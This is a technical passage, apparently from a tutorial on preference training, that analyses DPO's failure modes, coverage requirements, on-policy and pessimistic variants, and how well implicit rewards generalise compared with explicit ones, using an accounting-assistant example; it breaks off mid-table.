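The proof assumes that training can adjust the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of each response independently. The loss contains only the log ratios of chosen and rejected responses, so its gradient with respect to any other response's log ratio is zero.

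Training can raise or lower the probability of a response the dataset doesn't cover, regardless of its quality, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one. Suppose the policy keeps one score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. It gives the chosen response a probability of 10%, the rejected one 60% and an uncovered one 30%. A training step then raises the chosen response's score by 1 and lowers the rejected one's by 1. The weights become 0.27, 0.22 and 0.30, and dividing by their total of 0.79 gives 34% for the chosen response, 28% for the rejected one and 38% for the uncovered one. If the chosen response had started at 60% and the rejected one at 10%, the same step would have cut the uncovered response from 30% to 15%.

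A weaker version of the theorem does hold for this policy, namely that training never changes the relative odds of two uncovered responses. If the reference policy writes a wrong VAT entry twice as often as the right one, and the preference pairs contain neither, the wrong entry is still twice as likely after training.

Even this fails in a neural network, where responses share parameters. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and three responses, which have scores of $w_1$, $(w_1+w_2)/2$ and $w_2$. The reference policy writes each response a third of the time. Suppose the dataset contains only the second and third responses, and the second is always preferred. Training raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount. Once each weight has moved by 1, the policy writes the first response 67% of the time, the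 second 24% and the third 9%.

The response that won every comparison has become less likely, and the probability of one that no annotator saw has doubled. Song and colleagues point out that this can be useful, because it lets DPO reach a good response that the data lack. If the third answer gives only a figure, the second adds the journal entry, and the first also adds the rule behind it, the policy has extrapolated well. But if the third, second and first answers are 50, 150 and 250 words long, and bookkeepers want about 150, the policy has overshot.

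### When the chosen response loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the chosen responses' average log probability. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response's log probability drops by 2 and the rejected one's drops by 5, the gap grows by 3 and the loss improves.

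Earlier researchers had attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, interactions between training pairs or the SFT stage. Razin, Malladi and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary by training models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

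| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

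The displacement is harmless when the probability goes to another spelling of the same word, but in three of these rows some of the probability went to a word with a different or opposite meaning. Results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO.

The geometry is similar to that of the two-weight example. A language model represents each token as a vector, and the token's score depends on how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. In a simplified case, the vectors lie on a single scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the internal state in the positive direction, which helps "Yes" most. If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", moving the state by 2 gives 13% "No", 86% "Yes" and almost no "Never". Real models use thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the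 token vectors, but the same effect can occur.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a warning score for each pair. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, which makes displacement more likely. The score uses sums, so length also affects it. If all the states point the same way, a longer rejected response raises the score. A team that uses the score to filter pairs should check that the chosen responses in the remaining pairs are not mostly the longer ones.

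When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Close pairs, such as two answers that differ in one journal entry, can teach a fine distinction, but they are also the most likely to shift probability toward unintended responses. A drop in the chosen answer's probability doesn't show whether this has happened, so the team has to read the trained policy's responses.

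### How much coverage DPO needs

Coverage is the degree to which the dataset contains the kinds of response that a good policy would write. Formally, let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the pairs. It covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

If a policy writes a certain journal entry half the time and that entry makes up 1% of the responses in the data, $C$ must be at least 50. If the entry can never appear in the data, no finite $C$ is large enough.

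Song and colleagues take $\mu$ to be the reference policy and compare two conditions. Global coverage requires one constant $C$ to work for every possible policy, including one that always writes the rarest response. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount of order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. RLHF, which samples from the policy during training, has the same bound with the local constant in place of $C_{\text{global}}$.

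Global coverage is unrealistic for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. At least one must have a probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, so $C$ must be at least $10^{500}$. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage, using a counterexample with only three responses.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy writes only the first two. If DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.05 too low for both of these, then at a beta of 0.1 each has $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 39% of the total probability goes to the third response. The DPO loss does not change, because equal errors in the two rewards cancel. But the KL penalty in the true objective is infinite, because the policy now writes a response that the reference policy never would.

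A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of one in a billion and the other two were equally good, the penalty would be about 0.75 instead of infinite. That is still large when rewards range over a few points. But the counterexample proves only that the DPO loss permits such a policy, not that training will produce it.

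RLHF avoids this failure because it calculates the KL penalty on responses that the policy has just written. This guarantee requires a bounded reward model, which developers can ensure by clipping the scores. The guarantee is also loose at ordinary settings. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the KL divergence can reach 20, so the policy could write a response about 485 million ($e^{20}$) times as often as the reference policy does.

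Song and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no new labels, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. In their summarisation tests, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. It also cut the larger model's KL divergence from 69 to 49. On MT-Bench, which scores chat quality out of ten, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries.

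### Quality that rises and then falls

Over-optimisation happens when the policy keeps improving on the DPO loss while its responses get worse. Chen and colleagues had seen this in one small model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports it in larger ones, including models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs (full passes over the data) and then dropped well below its peak.

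Barla and colleagues attribute this to DPO treating an uncertain reward as if it were exact. Suppose one common kind of answer won 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and a rare kind won all three of its comparisons. The data place no upper limit on the rare kind's reward, so more training keeps making the model more likely to write it. An answer that people prefer only half the time has a one in eight chance of winning three comparisons in a row, so some of the many rare kinds in a large dataset will have won by luck.

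Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't help, because that checkpoint did not have the best win rate. Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an option because a team can't monitor response quality during training, but this seems too strong. They drew their own curves by judging responses from each epoch, and a team can do the same with saved checkpoints. Judging 200 answers per checkpoint gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so a team could notice a large drop but not find the exact peak.

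### Sampling new pairs from the policy

On-policy DPO replaces the fixed dataset with a loop:

1. Draw prompts from the target domain and have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. Ask a judge, which may be a person, a reward model or another language model, to mark the better one.
3. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, keeping the original reference policy.
4. Repeat with the updated policy.

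The loop helps because a better policy generates more informative pairs. If the policy gets a VAT entry right 1% of the time, about 20 in 1,000 pairs contain one right and one wrong entry. That number rises to 180 when the policy is right 10% of the time, and to 500 at 50%.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turned this into a convergence result. Earlier theory had treated coverage as fixed, but they followed how it changes from round to round. If each batch is large enough, every update moves the policy into a region with better coverage of the target, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the batch size limits it. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the two approaches need about

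$$n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

pairs, where $C$ now measures coverage through the features of the responses and $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 100,000 and about 5,000. They leave out large constants and some logarithms, so they describe only how the two costs grow.

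The exponential separation that Kim and colleagues describe is in the factor that multiplies $C$. For very small errors, both totals grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but with sampling, poor coverage no longer multiplies that term. The fixed-data bound applies to any method that learns only from pairs generated by the starting policy, but it describes a worst case. The on-policy result assumes a perfect judge, Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy whose scores are linear in known features.

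It also requires a first batch whose size is at least on the order of $C$. If the starting policy almost never writes a good response, the loop has too few good responses to learn from, as with the model that could recognise Hamiltonian cycles but never produce one. Kim and colleagues suggest that large batches matter most early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters. They also prove that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed sampling scheme chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward. Building this scheme requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt, so it remains mostly theoretical.

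If a team resets the reference policy to the latest model each round, instead of following the third step of the loop, every round applies the reward again. In the ideal case, five rounds at a beta of 0.1 then give the same result as one round at 0.02. Kim and colleagues saw a mild form of this with REBEL, a related method that fits reward differences and does reset the reference. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

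### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on summaries of forum posts, with a small Pythia model as the policy and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Over five rounds, on-policy DPO clearly beat DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. The model trained on only those pairs got worse after the first epoch. But the on-policy runs also had five times as many labelled pairs. Isolating the benefit of an updated policy would require giving the other runs just as many pairs, all written by the starting model.

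They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the judge. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate | TruthfulQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 52.5 | 75.9 |
| Fixed pairs, three epochs | 41.3% | 57.2 | 76.5 |
| On-policy, round 1 | 39.8% | 53.6 | 76.8 |
| On-policy, round 2 | 43.2% | 54.9 | 77.4 |
| On-policy, round 3 | 45.4% | 55.5 | 77.3 |

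On-policy DPO overtook DPO on the fixed pairs only after a second round, and it still trailed on TruthfulQA. On-policy training therefore has a moderate advantage for chat, but not for every ability.

Pan and colleagues tested a smaller share of on-policy data by adding on-policy rejected responses to a fixed dataset. With high-quality chosen responses, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-quality chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case, and TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points with the high-quality dataset. They kept the share low because others had reported that too much on-policy data makes training unstable. Kim and colleagues used only on-policy data for up to five rounds and saw steady improvement, so a high share of on-policy data doesn't cause instability by itself.

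The difference may come from which response in each pair the policy generates. In Kim and colleagues' loop, the policy's better response becomes the chosen one, so a good answer can be reinforced as soon as the policy generates it. Pan and colleagues' "online DPO" uses the policy only for rejected responses. As described earlier, this is close to SFT on the fixed chosen responses, and at a beta of 0.1 the pull towards the reference policy has a twentieth of the SFT loss's weight.

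This form of DPO also improved little on fixed pairs. On UltraFeedback, its win rate was 37.6%, against 36.5% for DPO trained on the best and worst responses in a fixed dataset, but it scored lower on knowledge (62.0 against 64.8), instruction following (74.5 against 77.4) and truthfulness (58.0 against 62.2). A team that generates fresh responses should therefore consider them for the chosen side of each pair too.

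Sampling new responses also doesn't correct the reward model that labels them. If that model was trained on chat data, training on its labels will move the accounting assistant towards chat preferences, and may do so more efficiently than a fixed dataset would.

### Being cautious with a fixed dataset

Sometimes a team can't collect new labels. Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), the method that Barla and colleagues introduced, tries to limit over-optimisation using the existing pairs alone. It splits the dataset into $L$ separate parts and trains a small adapter on each, all attached to the same frozen model. An answer that won by luck in one part probably didn't win in the others, so PEPO trusts each response only as much as the least favourable adapter does:

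$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

Here $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the adapters on a common scale. Suppose it is zero and three adapters give the following probabilities.

| Response | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Average | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 35% | 32% | 67% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 60% | 28% | 22% |

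Averaging would favour A, on which the adapters disagree, while PEPO favours B. Each adapter's loss also includes a correction that reduces the target reward gap. In the theory, this correction is 1.10 for an answer that won 4 of 5 comparisons but 0.01 for one that won 800 of 1,000.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, not of every possible policy. If three kinds of answer make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the data, the coverage constant is 1.1 for a policy that always writes the first kind and 1,000 for all policies. Two earlier methods, χ²PO and DPO with an added SFT loss, have similar guarantees but require knowing the distribution that produced the responses, or a policy close to it, which is rarely possible when the responses came from proprietary models.

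PEPO's proof treats every prompt and response as a separate table entry, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. It therefore guarantees nothing about accounting questions missing from the dataset. The proof also requires far more adapters than the experiments used. For a single prompt with three responses and 95% confidence, it requires 19, whereas the best results came from two or three.

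In those experiments, PEPO's win rate levelled off instead of falling. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama, against 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO with SFT. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. More adapters made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each adapter had less data. Sampling exactly from the formula requires generating whole responses and rejecting many of them, so the main experiments applied the minimum token by token, an approximation the theorem doesn't cover.

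PEPO can't supply missing coverage either. All the adapters start from the same model, so they may agree about a journal entry only because none has learned anything about it.

### Choosing what to do first

A company can test its starting policy before paying for preference training. It could sample 20 answers to each of 100 real accounting questions and have bookkeepers look for good ones. If the model answers a question well 5% of the time, 20 samples have a 64% chance of including at least one good answer.

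If the model's samples contain no good answer to most questions, SFT on good chosen responses should come first. It makes such answers likely enough to appear in later samples and brings the reference policy closer to the responses in the pairs. SFT is the cheapest step to run because it needs only one model in memory and no comparisons, though the company may have to pay experts to write the answers. The model also learns the answers' flaws, and it can get worse if it already writes better answers than those it is trained on. SFT does not prevent likelihood displacement, which appeared in the single-token experiments immediately after SFT on the chosen tokens.

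If the policy produces some good answers but more bad ones, sampling new responses is the better choice, provided the judge is reliable. Labelling is likely to be the main expense. Three rounds of 5,000 prompts require 30,000 responses and 15,000 comparisons, and at two minutes per comparison, bookkeepers would spend 500 hours labelling. A reward model can label most of the comparisons if bookkeepers first check it on a sample of the policy's own answers, and recheck it each round as those answers change.

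Without a reliable judge, the company can still train on fixed pairs and limit how far the policy drifts. HyPO requires generating responses during training but needs no further labels. PEPO instead adds computation whenever the model is used. Each of its adapters adds only about 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's parameters, but every answer requires all of them, and the company can't train the result further as a single model. The simplest option is to run ordinary DPO for one or two epochs, save checkpoints often, and have bookkeepers choose a checkpoint by comparing the answers each one produces.

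## Testing whether the learned reward holds on new data

A team can test whether the implicit reward a policy learned still ranks answers correctly outside the source domain by using it to score pairs of answers that people have already compared. This doesn't require generating any responses from the trained policy. Bookkeepers can judge the policy by reading its answers, but their verdict doesn't show whether the reward still ranks answers correctly.

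### Four sets of pairs

The test needs pairs that played no part in training. For an accounting assistant trained on general chat, they fall into four sets:

| | Chat questions | Accounting questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses from the chatbots behind the training data** | Held-out source pairs | Prompt shift alone |
| **Responses from the company's own model** | Response shift alone | Both shifts |

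The same annotators should label all four sets under the same instructions, because otherwise a drop in accuracy could come from preference shift. Bookkeepers can then relabel the accounting pairs to measure preference shift separately. All pairs that share a prompt should go into either the training set or the test set, so that memorized responses can't raise the reward's test accuracy.

The team then compares the implicit rewards of the two responses in each pair. Beta scales both rewards equally, so the team can leave it out and score each response by its log probability under the trained policy minus its log probability under the reference policy. According to *Reward Auditor* (2025), evaluators without access to the reference policy set its probability to 1 and use the trained policy's log probability alone. This shortcut can change which response scores higher. Suppose a long chosen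 response has a log probability of −80 under the trained policy and −84 under the reference, and a short rejected one has −40 and −41. The chosen response scores higher, 4 to 1. Without the reference, the rejected one scores higher, mainly because short responses have higher probabilities. A company that trains its own model has the reference policy and should use it.

The team should also train an explicit reward model from the same starting model on the same pairs, tune both rewards with equal effort, and check that they fit the training data about equally well. If both rewards drop ten points on accounting questions, the cause is probably the dataset or harder pairs. If only the implicit reward drops, the cause is more likely how it computes its score.

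### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose one reward ranks 70% of pairs correctly and the other 67%. With a separate sample for each reward, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each sample needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33\big]}{(0.70 - 0.67)^2} \approx 3{,}750$$

pairs. Scoring the same pairs with both rewards is cheaper, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If $d$ is the share of pairs that exactly one of them ranks correctly, the requirement becomes

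$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{(0.70 - 0.67)^2}$$

This gives about 1,740 pairs when $d$ is 20% and 870 when it is 10%. At two minutes per comparison, 1,740 pairs take 58 hours to label. If the two rewards made their mistakes independently, $d$ would be 43%. Even then, about 3,760 shared pairs would be enough, about half the 7,500 that two separate samples require.

The team needs still more data to show that the implicit reward loses more accuracy than the explicit one in a new domain, because the source and target gaps both contain sampling error. With $d$ at 20%, the team needs about 3,500 pairs in each domain to detect a gap that widens by three points. Published experiments often use sets of 200 pairs, which can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more between two rewards.

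More pairs don't reduce the variation between training runs. In one experiment below, the implicit reward's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across three runs that differed only in random seed, so the team should train each kind of reward several times.

### The first systematic comparison

Lin and colleagues ran this kind of test on three models and three training sets: UltraFeedback, the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, and Chatbot Arena, which contains conversations in which users voted between two chatbots. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets, including web research answers and summaries. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds.

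| Model | Training data | Source: implicit | Source: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Anthropic | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Anthropic | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
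| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Anthropic | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

In the source domain, the implicit and explicit rewards are nearly equal, averaging 76.7% and 76.6%. On the other datasets, the explicit reward is ahead in all nine rows, even where the implicit reward was clearly better in the source domain, as with Gemma 7B on the Anthropic data. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward loses 3 points on average, and 7 at most, relative to the explicit reward. No row has a gap above 4.9 points, so the 7-point maximum must come from a single test set or from the controlled tests described below.

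Outside the source domain, the explicit reward dropped by about 10 points on average and the implicit one by about 13. Switching to an explicit reward would therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

The explicit reward's advantage is also less uniform than it appears from the averages. Lin and colleagues report that the explicit reward was better in 52.4% of comparisons in the source domain and 95.2% outside it. But for Gemma 2B, the only model with published results for each test set, the implicit reward was better in 4 of 15 comparisons outside the source domain, by up to 1.3 points. The 95.2% is therefore probably based on averages over several test sets.

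Lin and colleagues tested prompt shift and response shift separately in two controlled tests with Gemma 2B. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same group of people had labelled. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled using the dataset's original procedure. The explicit reward did better in both tests, though the results appear only in a chart. The first test didn't fully isolate prompt shift, since summaries of news articles also read differently from summaries of Reddit posts.

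All the models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and all the data was in English. The training covered chat, instruction following and summaries, but not reasoning or code. Lin and colleagues chose their training settings with the two Gemma models on UltraFeedback and reused them everywhere else. In that search, the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%, a spread almost as large as the average drop in accuracy they later found. Because they selected for accuracy in the source domain, a different beta or learning rate might have transferred better.

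### Is writing the answer the hard part?

The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is evidence against one explanation for the gap. According to this explanation, because an implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, the model must learn to generate good responses as well as rank them, and its ranking suffers if generating is harder than checking. In the experiment, however, the implicit reward ranked routes almost perfectly even though the model could not generate a single valid one.

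Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions, regardless of how many preference pairs there are or what they cover. These conditions include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, as in the case where Shi and colleagues found the two methods tied. Any advantage for RLHF must therefore come from a condition that fails in practice. Of the explanations they examined, Swamy and colleagues found most support for the idea that a good reward is often simpler than a good policy and so easier to learn, which Shi and colleagues also favour. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward.

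Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain why RLHF produces better policies, but not why implicit rewards rank less accurately. A separate reward model could therefore help the accounting company train a better assistant even if DPO's implicit reward ranked accounting answers just as well.

### Reliance on particular words

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the tokens themselves. The idea is easiest to see when every response is a single word and training changes only the output vectors that convert the model's internal state into word scores. Let $h$ be that state after the prompt and $U_v$ the vector for word $v$. For a pair with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected, the gap in log probability is

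$$\log \pi(\text{yes}) - \log \pi(\text{no}) = (U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

The softmax total cancels, so the loss changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no". If "certainly" and "nope" never occur in the training data, their scores don't change, and the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. However long training lasts, the reward ties on every pair of unseen words, which counts as 50% accuracy.

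An explicit reward model instead multiplies one trained vector by the state $h_{\bar y}$ that the network reaches after reading the response. A training step on chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ changes the reward of an unseen response $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$h_{\bar y} \cdot (h_{y_w} - h_{y_l})$$

If the state after "certainly" resembles the state after "yes", then "certainly" gains too. In longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of a word in the chosen response can lower the probability of another word that would fit equally well at the same point, which lowers the reward of a paraphrase that uses that other word.

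Razin and colleagues trained four small models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked responses with the original wording perfectly on new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to 2%.

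The wording of the paraphrases may explain why accuracy fell so far below 50%. Both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response would be", while in training only rejected responses began with "My". An implicit reward that penalised this opening would rank nearly every paraphrased pair wrongly. This would still be reliance on a superficial cue, consistent with the explanation, but other paraphrases might have lowered accuracy less.

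### Results on realistic data

The same researchers also trained six models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test responses. Each test set had 200 pairs.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
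| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. The explicit reward ranks the reworded pairs better, but it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by about the same amount, and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. They explain the initial gap by noting that held-out responses also express familiar ideas in new words. That is plausible, but it means the chat results alone don't show whether the implicit reward handles new wording poorly or is worse in general.

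Their experiment with mathematics gives clearer support. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both rewards ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in a different form, the explicit reward ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit reward only 51.5%. This result comes from one test set, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the size of that set.

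Further tests ruled out two other causes. The pattern stayed the same when the explicit reward averaged the network's states over the whole response instead of using only the last one, and when the implicit reward had no reference policy. It also held for a third kind of reward model, which scores an answer by the probability the language model gives to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct.

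The token explanation doesn't predict that implicit rewards will do better than explicit ones on mathematics and code after chat training, and Razin and colleagues don't establish why they do. Their results also conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. The order reversed after training on Chatbot Arena, with the explicit reward at 62.0% and the implicit reward at 73.6%.

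The amount of data may explain part of this. Lin and colleagues trained for one or two passes over a far larger set of UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs, until both rewards ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. The explicit reward may need more varied chat data to rank mathematical answers correctly. Data size could also explain why only Razin and colleagues found a large gap on UltraFeedback's own held-out pairs, since Shi and colleagues found that the explicit reward's advantage grew as the data shrank. Training both rewards on the same sets of 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 pairs would test this explanation.

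*RMGAP* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow diverse preferences, also ranked explicit rewards above an implicit one. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO, an open model built on Llama 3.1, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% and 68.0% for two versions of an explicit reward model also built on Llama 3.1. The implicit reward picked the best of several responses 31.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% and 46.6% for the explicit ones. These models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using an implicit rather than an explicit reward.

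This evidence leaves open which reward the accounting company should trust. Explanations of VAT rules resemble chat, where explicit rewards have usually transferred better, but depreciation schedules are closer to mathematics, where the results conflict. The company's test set should contain enough of both to report their results separately.

### Keeping an explicit reward

If the explicit reward does better on the company's own pairs, it can be used to score responses while DPO still trains the policy, for example in the on-policy loop. Lin and colleagues compared the two rewards in that role with Gemma 2B. In each round, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the new pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

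| Judge | Before training | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The explicit reward raised ordinary DPO's AlpacaEval score by 3.8 points, and the implicit reward raised it by 1.0. But AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so if the two final scores were independent, their difference of 2.7 points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The result is consistent with the accuracy tests but is weak evidence by itself.

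Another option is to distil the explicit reward into the policy, which requires no new responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first train an explicit reward model $r$ and use it to score every response in the dataset once. They then train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the difference between the two scores in each pair:

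$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta \log \rho(y_1) + \beta \log \rho(y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.2, the target gap is 0.8. The loss for numerical ratings uses the same target, but here a reward model supplies the ratings. At a beta of 0.1, training should multiply the odds of the better answer by about 3,000 and then stop. DPO has no such stopping point for a pair with a single label.

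Distillation doesn't use the labels directly, so the company could add pairs of answers to real accounting questions without paying anyone to compare them. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, because it isn't needed once training ends. Fisch and colleagues prove that a perfect fit gives the same policy as ideal RLHF, provided that every possible response can occur in the data. No real dataset is that complete, so the guarantee doesn't extend to responses that neither the data nor the reward model covers. The policy could also match the scores by relying on particular words. Including several phrasings of each answer might reduce that risk, though Fisch and colleagues did not test it.

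The researchers tested a misleading length cue. They used an "oracle" reward model to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. They judged the trained policies by the oracle's score. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the methods with distillation beat DPO, and the best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

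This setup favours distillation in two ways. The oracle is an explicit reward model built from the same language model as the reward models being distilled, so its preferences may be unusually easy for them to learn. The ensemble also depended on knowing in advance that length was the misleading cue. An ensemble of different checkpoints from one training run brought no benefit.

On the Anthropic helpfulness data without an added bias, the ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%. Distilling a single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%. Fisch and colleagues call the improvement on unbiased data modest but consistent, which seems generous because the single-model version only tied with DPO. Distillation is therefore most promising when a team suspects a particular bias and can build reward models that differ in it.

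### A less accurate reward can belong to a better policy

Lin and colleagues overstate the link between reward and policy when they write that the implicit reward's effectiveness directly implies how good the learned policy is. Accuracy counts every pair equally, while a policy's quality depends on the responses it usually generates.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, from best to worst, and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. Two DPO models, both trained at a beta of 0.1, have learned these implicit rewards:

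| | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Pairs ranked correctly | Chance of writing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 67% | 98% |
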